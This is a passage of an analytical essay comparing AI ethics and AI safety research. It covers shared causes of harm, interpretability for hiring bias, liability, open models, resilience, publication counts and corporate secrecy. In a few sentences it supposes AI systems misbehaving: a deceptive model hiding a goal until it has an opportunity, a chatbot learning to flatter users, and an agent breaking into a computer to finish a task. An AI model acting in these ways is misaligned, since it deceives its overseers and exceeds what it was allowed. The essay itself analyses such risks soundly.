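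The words "near-term" and "long-term" also hide several separate disagreements. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that researchers may differ over whether to study present or more advanced AI, immediate or lasting effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and all harms or only extreme ones. These are all matters of degree. Even a crude division by the first two distinctions reveals work that the usual labels leave out.

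| | Effects felt soon | Effects that last for decades |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use today | A bank's software turns down a sound loan application | People get used to constant monitoring and stop expecting privacy |
| Much more capable AI | Most accountants lose their jobs within a year | People permanently lose control of AI |

People usually call AI's handling of loan applications a near-term issue and loss of control over AI a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected the lasting effects of present systems, such as the loss of privacy. Dividing issues crudely into near-term and long-term can also make people argue past each other. For example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

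Some of these disagreements have narrowed since 2020. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is much less convincing after the mathematical proofs of 2026, and safety researchers can now study deception in models that companies already sell. Disagreement over values has not narrowed in the same way. Someone who believes the worst-off people alive today should come first may still choose to work on discrimination, however soon superintelligence arrives.

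### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree about values can still support the same law. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit cases where a disagreement seems unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

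Stix and Maas suggest that people with different concerns about AI could still agree on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and on policies for military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from surveillance and manipulation. For example, someone worried about next month's election and someone worried that a future AI could talk people into giving it power could both support a rule against AI-generated propaganda.

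The argument for unity between near-term and long-term AI researchers is partly historical. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set shared standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who opposed anti-missile systems helped to bring about a treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to influence policy. Three examples are too few to show that unity caused these outcomes, and governments had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

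Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Signing one early may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which would hide the dispute without requiring anyone to do anything. An agreement that names the tests a product must pass is harder to reach but much more useful.

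### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues that some present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, and present harms such as biased hiring software play no part. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them and eliminates humans so that they cannot switch it off.

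Accumulative risk is the danger that many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040, after AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or the government riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

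Work on a single social harm could greatly reduce the chance of a later catastrophe. Suppose a blackout leads to collapse only if the banks, the food supply, reliable news and trust in the government all fail as well. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the probability that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If years of fraud, propaganda and unemployment have raised each chance to 50 percent, the probability is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. Bringing just one of the four back down to 10 percent would reduce it to 1 in 80. Real failures are not independent, since people who distrust the government may also empty their bank accounts, so these figures are only an illustration.

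The weak point of the argument is the claim that society could not recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that connected societies can recover, partly because they can share vaccines and information. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the accumulative path and wants researchers to test it with simulations. The paper makes a good case for studying that path but does not show that it is as likely as the decisive one.

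Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications, so the argument covers only some social harms even if it is right. A voice assistant that often misunderstands people with a regional accent is unfair to them, but it is unlikely to help bring down a government. A foundation that funded work on social harms only to prevent catastrophe might therefore pay for research on propaganda but neglect research on how well voice assistants understand accents.

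Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* describes another slow path to lasting harm, one that needs no triggering crisis. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in extreme inequality without any collapse. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival could accept the Cambridge argument.

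### Shared causes and incident reports

Near-term and long-term work can help each other when the harms they address share a cause, when researchers can use the same method for both, when both need the same institution, or when an early rule shapes later ones.

Two harms share a cause if correcting one fault would reduce both. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from its users, and the chatbot learns to agree with whatever they say. It might encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and it might assure an engineer that dangerous code is safe. If schools, hospitals and software firms all reported such incidents to one office, an analyst might notice the pattern and have the company correct the training before the same fault caused something worse. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

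This works only if the office receives reports of both kinds. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers defines a reportable incident mainly in terms of catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control. A developer whose model rejected thousands of qualified women for jobs would not normally have to report it. Requiring developers to report ordinary harms as well would produce far more reports, and the office would need enough staff to read them.

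Many harms also have unrelated causes. Hiring software may discriminate because it learned from an employer's past decisions, whereas an AI agent may break into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Researchers would learn almost nothing about the agent from thousands of reports about the hiring software. Because some harms do share causes, it still makes sense to collect reports together, but solving current problems won't necessarily solve future ones.

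### Shared methods and the inside of a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna named interpretability as a problem that matters both now and in the longer term in a 2018 article on the Future of Life Institute's website. Roytburg and Miller (2025) note in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that ethics researchers who want transparency have a similar aim, although the two communities seldom write papers together.

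Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, applied interpretability to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they asked language models to choose candidates for interview and included realistic details about the employer, interview rates for candidates of different races or sexes differed by up to 12 percent, even when the instructions warned against bias. They then identified the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This typically reduced the difference to under 1 percent.

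This is good evidence that one method can serve both communities, but a method that works on bias may not work on loss of control. Researchers can check whether they have removed a bias by using paired job applications, but they have no equally simple check for a hidden goal, because a deceptive model might behave well until it had an opportunity to act. They can plant a goal in a model and see whether their tools find it, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

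Interpretability also doesn't provide much of what ethics researchers want. A rejected applicant needs a reason that a court or an employer will understand, which a description of the model's internal activity doesn't give. Kasirzadeh sees interpretability as a sign that methods can move between the fields, but adds that researchers still need to find out what else it would take to make ethical frameworks work for catastrophic risks.

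### Shared institutions and outside testing

People who test models for bias and people who test them for dangerous abilities both need access to the models, legal protection if they publish unfavorable results, and an income that does not depend on the company they are testing. A law that gave qualified outsiders these things would help both groups, even if they never worked together.

Their tests are less alike. Suppose hiring software accepts 12 percent of applicants from one group and 10 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a tester needs about 3,800 applications from each group. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen requires a few expert biologists, a secure building and perhaps a version of the model without its safeguards. An institute that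 could fund only one of these projects would still have to choose between them.

After the British government told its AI Security Institute to stop working on bias, the institute's buildings, staff and access to models no longer helped researchers studying discrimination. An institution shared by near-term and long-term work needs a remit or a reserved budget that a minister cannot easily change. Otherwise, the side with less political support may lose its place and have no separate institution to return to.

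### Early rules and companion chatbots

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that today's policies could affect long-term outcomes. Liability law is a good place to look for such effects, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

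Later courts could face the same questions about an AI agent that empties a customer's bank account or shuts down a factory. If a developer is responsible for what a chatbot says after weeks of conversation, it is harder to argue that nobody is responsible for what an agent does after weeks of unsupervised work. A rule that began with a case about a vulnerable teenager could make companies more careful with far more capable systems. But the rule might not spread, because companies often settle such cases before a court decides the main question, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow a Florida trial court.

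Liability becomes less useful as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, a thousandth of the expected damage. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Governments would need to add measures that apply before any harm occurs, such as compulsory insurance or safety tests, and rules made for chatbots may not prepare them to do so.

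### Open models and clean data

Limits on open models can set these aims against each other. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run or change it. Users can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it once it is published. Limiting publication would make it harder for a criminal to create sexual images of real people, or to get help with a biological weapon from a more capable model. But it would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few large ones. Outside researchers would need the owner's permission to repeat Karvonen and Marks's experiment on a leading model.

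Both sides of this dispute include people with near-term concerns and people with long-term ones. Someone worried about fake images and someone worried about engineered pandemics may both want limits on access to models. A competition lawyer may oppose those limits because of their effect on prices today, and a researcher who fears an AI-enabled coup may oppose them because too few people would control the best models. The kind of agreement on cautious publishing that Stix and Maas propose could fail once it had to specify who may still use a restricted model. Restricting only the most dangerous models would leave most academic work unaffected, but a monopoly over those models would also matter most.

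Kasirzadeh proposes centralised international oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor smaller harms in each sector and share their findings. The two levels could well support each other. But an authority with the power to decide who may build advanced AI could also add to the surveillance and loss of rights that Kasirzadeh lists among the accumulative risks, so it would need supervision too.

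Cleaning training data creates a milder conflict, over money and time. Removing prejudiced text, or adding examples from groups the data underrepresents, may make a model fairer but do little to keep a superintelligence under control. Swoboda and colleagues retell the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Midas got what he asked for rather than what he wanted, and biased information was not the cause. A system trained on perfectly fair data could misinterpret its instructions in the same way.

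Other kinds of data cleaning do reduce catastrophic risks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training a set of models. The models then resisted learning the missing material, even when trained on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about such threats. A developer could publish a model like this with less risk, which would ease the dispute over open models. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and the method was not designed to stop a model from pursuing goals of its own.

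### Resilience under either forecast

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid some of these choices by asking what would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and people need time to adopt them. They also expect humans to remain in control.

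Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better protected against a criminal gang, a faulty update and a rogue AI. Drastic measures to control superintelligence could do a lot of harm if it never arrives. For example, a government that allowed only two companies to build advanced AI would have created a duopoly for nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality is a likely downside of a normal technology, and such a duopoly would make it worse.

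Narayanan used to accept the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have benefited from each other's influence on policy since President Biden's executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation based on similar ideas (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether AI will start improving itself. But they still think human and organisational change, more than models' abilities, will limit how fast society changes. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are consistent with this, because a model can prove a theorem long before a hospital reorganises its wards around AI. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They see AI alignment,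 the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one part of a broad set of defences.

People who expect superintelligence soon think this underestimates how unusual AI is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on both governance and alignment. They could add that resilience works best against opponents no cleverer than the defenders. If a country's electricity can be cut off in 100 ways and the government blocks 90 of them, a gang that knows only one way, chosen at random, will fail nine times out of ten, but a superintelligence that can examine all 100 will find the ten that still work.

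Blocking the 90 would still be worthwhile, since it might delay the superintelligence or force it to act where people could see it. Resilience therefore has some value under either forecast, but much more if AI remains a tool that people use. It also takes years to build, so if superintelligence arrives in two years, control research may matter more than new hospital procedures, and the two would then compete for money.

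In November 2025, Kapoor and others published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two sides kept their very different forecasts but agreed on measures such as independent audits, more openness from developers, and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own. This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. But the two sides agreed mainly on how to govern powerful AI, which does not settle how much a foundation should spend on work against discrimination.

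### Who gains from a joint project

A joint project can produce more in total and still leave one field worse off. Suppose a foundation usually gives $5 million each to research on bias and research on control, but could instead spend the whole $10 million on interpretability. Assume a dollar spent on interpretability is as useful for control as a dollar of specialised control research, but only 30 percent as useful for bias as a dollar of specialised bias research, because sending out pairs of made-up applications is often a cheaper way to detect discrimination. Switching to interpretability would then give control the equivalent of $10 million in specialised research, up from $5 million, but give bias the equivalent of only $3 million, down from $5 million.

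| How the foundation spends $10 million | Value for bias, in millions of dollars of specialised research | Value for control, in millions of dollars of specialised research |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million on each subject separately | 5 | 5 |
| $10 million on interpretability | 3 | 10 |
| $7 million on interpretability and $3 million on bias | 5.1 | 7 |

Spending everything on interpretability raises the total from 10 to 13 but cuts the value for bias by 40 percent. The foundation could truthfully say that its grant served both causes, even though it had crowded out research on discrimination. In general, a joint project is better for both sides than an even split only if each dollar spent on it is more than half as useful to each side as a dollar of specialised research.

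Liability law and legal access for outside testers probably meet that condition, because both sides can use the same rule without giving up much research money. Incident reporting may meet it if the law covers ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. Interpretability and shared testing institutes are less likely to meet it, because their methods, staff and political support may favour work on control or security. They could still benefit both sides if funders set aside some money for work on social harms, as the foundation does when it reserves $3 million for bias.

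## What researchers publish, and who sets the agenda

If one kind of AI research has displaced another, the loss should eventually show in what researchers publish. Several groups have counted papers to find out which subjects are growing and how much influence companies have. None could count AGI research separately, because few authors label a paper as a step towards AGI, and the same method may serve both an AGI project and a photo app. Their counts are more useful for comparing safety research with ethics research, or companies with universities, than for measuring what the pursuit of AGI displaces.

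### A narrowing field before ChatGPT

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, first circulated in 2020, tested whether AI researchers were converging on fewer subjects. They took 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to sort the summaries into more than 550 topics. One of their measures of variety is an index that economists also use for market concentration:

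H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one topic's share of the field. If ten topics have equal shares, H is 0.1. If one topic grows to 55 percent and the other nine shrink to 5 percent each, H rises to about 0.33, and the field is about as concentrated as one with three equal topics.

This measure and a related one show that variety rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) spread to new problems. From 2017 it stopped rising and may have begun to fall. Klinger and colleagues got broadly the same result when they changed the software and when they drew the same number of papers from each year.

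But AI research expanded very fast in these years, so a topic could grow even while its share fell. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas researchers were exploring. They add that some variety has little value, for example when academics stick to an old method because they lack the equipment for a better one.

Papers with at least one company author were less varied than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, online recommendations, advertising and getting more out of their chips. Academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, and the law and ethics of AI. This pattern seems to reflect commercial interests more than the pursuit of AGI. Google and Facebook earn most of their money from advertising, and predicting clicks on advertisements isn't necessary for building a human-level machine.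 However, the companies also specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and DeepMind regarded that as a route to general intelligence.

MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, along with Google and Microsoft, had some of the least varied AI research for their size, although the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. These universities also work with companies more than most universities do. They may have taken on the companies' interests, or the universities and companies may both have adopted the method that was working. Klinger and colleagues say they did not test whether companies caused the narrowing, and suggest following researchers who move from a university to a company to see whether their research topics change.

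For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, to see what researchers said their work was for. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The papers mostly emphasised the work's performance, efficiency, novelty or ability to generalise.

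One of the 100 papers discussed harm, so at most one from 2008 and 2009 did. Few researchers were interested in human-level AI then, and it had little funding. Later enthusiasm for AGI may have helped preserve the habit of ignoring harm, but it is unlikely to have started it. Some of these omissions are also harmless, because someone writing about a faster sorting method may have nothing useful to say about society.

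### Company papers get more attention

Companies write a minority of AI papers, but those papers get more citations. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. Company papers still received about twice as many after the researchers adjusted for subject, year and number of institutions.

For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022 to see who funded the research, rather than who employed the authors. Companies funded 4 percent of papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. These figures are low partly because a company's own employees may not list their salaries as funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly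 cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Authors with company funding also cited one another slightly more than expected, and cited fewer older papers.

Students have a reason to work on the subjects of widely cited papers, so this influence could draw people away from neglected ones. But companies also hire researchers who were already influential. Gnewuch and Ruas mention an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry, and many of them would have been widely cited wherever they worked.

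A study of leading journals found that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Companies may therefore influence the research that is supposed to examine them. A financial tie does not show that an author avoided any question, and some of the papers might not exist without company money. But the count leaves out any studies that researchers never proposed because a sponsor would have disliked them.

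### What companies study about their own models

More recent work separates research on making a model behave as intended from research on what happens when people use it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

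Overall, safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12 percent of the universities' papers. The companies' safety work increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities did nearly all the work on bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers on generative AI for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found such words in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and companies published 8. Only 6 company papers dealt with behavioural effects such as persuasion or flattery, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

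These searches were crude. The medical search would miss a paper that mentioned "patients" but never used the words "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance". The searches also picked up many papers unrelated to risk. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the financial ones as safety and reliability research. Most of the others may have been about making AI more useful to hospitals and banks, so the share of papers that examined the dangers was probably below 4 or 6 percent.

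The difference between companies and universities is also small. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers and counted 1,527 company papers, of which 67 mentioned a risky use. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93, or 26 more in just over five years. Universities had not made AGI their mission, yet they neglected these subjects almost as much, probably in part because companies hold the records of how people use chatbots and let few outsiders see them.

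Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk. A company that publishes how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice gives evidence to people who may sue it. Alignment, by contrast, makes a model follow instructions, which makes it easier to sell. A company with no interest in AGI would have the same commercial reasons to study alignment and keep quiet about medical mistakes.

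The ideological explanation is that alignment research grew out of worry about machines that act on their own, so its researchers look for danger inside the model rather than in how a company sells it. This may well describe how many of them think, but it does not explain why a company with billions of dollars would not also hire a few psychologists to study addiction and publish the results.

The goal of AGI might still matter if companies racing to reach it feel they have no time for such studies. Testing that would require comparing them with companies that do not have the goal, and this sample contains none. By 2025, all five were either trying to build AGI or had invested heavily in a company that was.

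### Safety overtakes ethics

Roytburg and Miller counted papers from the whole field instead of a few institutions. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, then used a Google model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both.

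The six-year totals for safety and ethics are almost equal, which suggests that safety did not simply push ethics out. But a six-year total can hide a reversal, so the yearly figures also matter.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives yearly figures for ten conferences. It counts a paper as safety research only if it concerns the misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable AI, or ways to understand and secure such systems. Roytburg and Miller also included general work on robustness and explanation. Using the narrower definition, Silva counts 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers over the six years.

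| Papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 |
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 |

The number of safety papers jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and in 2025 it passed the number of ethics papers. Silva sees this as part of a wider change in which safety has come to overshadow ethics. But the number of ethics papers has grown faster than the field as a whole since 2020. If it had only kept pace with the growth in all papers, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025, roughly 290 fewer than there were.

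Counts like these can rule out a high displacement rate but not a low one. Between 2020 and 2025 the yearly number of safety papers rose by 1,248. If each of those extra papers had displaced one ethics paper, then without the growth in safety there would have been 2,461 ethics papers in 2025, or 12 percent of the total. That is hard to believe, since ethics never had more than about 7 percent in these years. If every ten extra safety papers had displaced one ethics paper, ethics would have had 6.6 percent without the growth in safety, instead of the actual 6.0 percent. That is entirely plausible, and it would mean that about 125 ethics papers were missing in 2025 alone.

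The three conferences that specialise in ethics published 32 percent of ethics papers in 2023–25, down from 40 percent in 2020–22, so ethics research did not shift to its own conferences either. At the big conferences on machine learning and language, ethics made up 4.2 percent of papers in 2025, about the same as its 2020–25 average.

Silva's classification also makes it less likely that papers about catastrophe displaced other research. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Only 28 of the 2,182 were about controlling AI that might resist control, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Many people study interpretability because they fear a catastrophe, but their papers are mostly about how present models work.

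There is little sign that the growth of safety research helped work on racial discrimination. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race in the summary and none named Black communities, partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also checked how all 254 papers focused on race described the harm, whatever their group, and found that only 3 used the language of safety. Several of the 254 showed that filters for toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. Such filters are supposed to make AI safer, but the researchers presented the fault as a problem of ethics. A language model classified the papers from their titles and summaries, so work that discusses race only in the main text is missing.

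Conference papers are a poor guide to research on automation, because economists do most research on AI and jobs and they publish elsewhere. Silva found just 58 conference papers in six years that were mainly about labour, a category that included the work of people who label data for AI.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, also found growth in research on responsible AI, a label that covers both safety and ethics. Papers on the subject at six conferences rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. Those on security and safety rose by 23 percent to 641, those on fairness and bias by 13 percent to 462, and those on privacy by 33 percent to 248. At the four general conferences, responsible AI accounted for about 8 percent of papers, much the same as in 2019.

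Although the number of papers rose worldwide, it fell sharply in the United States, where most of the companies that want to build AGI are based. Papers with American authors dropped from 788 to 394, while those with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. Local crowding out could explain the American fall if laboratories there had hired the people who used to write such papers, but it would be odd for that to halve the number in one year after years of growth. President Trump's cuts to research don't explain it well either, because researchers had finished many of these papers before he took office in January 2025. The database may instead have changed how it recorded authors' countries. In Stanford HAI's much larger count of all AI publications, the share with no known country rose to 39 percent in 2024, probably because of such a change.

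### Two communities that seldom work together

Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in who works with whom. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection, connecting any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of these connections joined people from the same community, a measure called homophily. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to community, the share would have been about half.

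They also classed 51 percent of the same authors as mixed, meaning that their papers contained both safety and ethics terms. If half of all regular authors work on both subjects, it seems strange that more than four-fifths of collaborations stay within one.

Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated connections to mixed authors, but their other percentages make it possible to work out. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' connections were to other safety researchers, and that 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' connections were to other ethics researchers. If there are only two groups, each connection between them must be matched by 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. The overall homophily is then

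(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831,

which is exactly the published figure. The calculation therefore seems to have used two groups, with no separate group for mixed authors.

Roytburg and Miller most likely put each mixed author on the side that the author's papers leaned towards. Someone with four papers on tricking chatbots and one on gender bias would then count as a safety researcher. They can't have left the mixed authors out, because under their definitions a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. A paper written together by two such people would make at least one of them mixed. Without mixed authors, there would be no connections between the groups, and homophily would be 100 percent.

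If that is right, the two figures are compatible. About half of regular authors have used the language of both fields, but most of their co-authors lean the same way they do. But both figures are probably too high. The word "transparency" appears in both lists of search terms, so some authors may count as mixed without having worked on two subjects. The homophily figure is inflated because the paper that connects co-authors also helps determine how each is classified. A safety paper by ten people creates 45 connections and moves all ten towards a safety classification.

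Another of their results makes the division look less deep. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly more likely to be linked this closely to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, perhaps because ethics covers subjects as different as privacy and copyright.

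Even complete separation between the safety and ethics communities would not be evidence that one is displacing the other. Heart surgeons and dentists rarely write papers together, and neither group shrinks because the other grows. Separation might even limit displacement, since a field that recruits from elsewhere in machine learning takes few people from ethics. The communities could still compete for grants, jobs and conference places. To help settle whether they compete for people, someone could use Roytburg and Miller's data to count how many authors who wrote about ethics in 2020 and 2021 had switched to safety by 2025, and how many had gone the other way.

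### What companies keep to themselves

All of these counts miss unpublished research, and companies are publishing less of what they know. Strauss and colleagues found that most of the institutions they followed released fewer public papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying strategic papers on generative AI by six months to keep competitors from using them. DeepMind had also taken on Google's main AI product, Gemini, which made it less of a pure research laboratory.

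Stanford HAI reports similar changes across the industry. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the 95 notable AI models in 2025, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. AI developers' average score on a 100-point openness index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

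Companies can now affect what other people study by selling them models, so the fall in highly cited papers does not mean that companies have lost influence. Roytburg and Miller, Silva, and Strauss and colleagues used models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI to sort the papers in their studies of research on the harms of AI.

Secrecy can bias a count in either direction, depending on what a company hides. A company might, for example, complete 100 projects a year, of which 80 make its models more capable, 10 concern alignment and 10 concern social harms.

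| What the company publishes | Capability papers | Alignment papers | Social-harm papers | Social harms as a share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 40 | 5 | 5 | 11 percent if alignment is left out, 10 percent overall |
| A tenth of its capability work and half of the rest | 8 | 5 | 5 | 28 percent overall |
| A tenth of its social-harm work and half of the rest | 40 | 5 | 1 | 2 percent overall |

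The company does the same research in every row. If it starts to hide its capability work from competitors, it appears to have become much more interested in social harms, but if it hides studies that could be used against it in court, it appears to have stopped studying them.

Companies have reasons to withhold both research on the harms of AI and research on its capabilities. Strauss and colleagues' figure of 4 percent may understate how much companies know about medical errors or persuasion, because those are the findings their lawyers would least want published. The steady 8 percent that Stanford HAI found for responsible AI may overstate the subject's share of all research, because so much capability work no longer appears at conferences. Companies have the most reason to hide research they consider a real step towards AGI, so published papers are likely to understate the growth of AGI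 research more than that of any other kind. This makes it harder to tell what that growth displaced.

Staffing changes at companies are another kind of evidence. Google objected to a paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. Gebru lost her job in December 2020, although Google says she resigned, and the company dismissed Mitchell two months later. Klinger and colleagues take the episode as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of their technology. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

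Safety researchers have lost teams too. In 2023 OpenAI set up a group to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the group less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

These cases suggest that the race to build and sell more capable models may be taking resources from work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. They don't fit the idea that fear of catastrophe is taking resources from work on present harms, since the team most concerned with catastrophe also disappeared. But three companies are not a representative sample, and closing a team does not always end its work. OpenAI said it would spread the group's research across the company. Outsiders could check such a statement if companies published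 how many staff and how much computing power they give to each kind of research, including secret research.

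## Where the money for AI research goes

Outsiders can track money for AI research more easily than unpublished work, because listed companies have to report what they spend and many foundations publish their grants. Most of the money comes from companies, governments, and foundations concerned with either catastrophic risk or AI's effects on society. These funders don't categorize their spending the same way, and the largest totals include a lot that isn't research.

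### Companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at as much as $828 billion by also counting up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI.

Capital spending buys things a company will use for years. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. A server might be used for research one day and to select advertisements the next. Capital spending also leaves out most researchers' salaries. Adding capital spending to research budgets would count some computers twice. SpaceX,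 for example, rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the same machine can appear in both SpaceX's capital spending and Anthropic's research costs.

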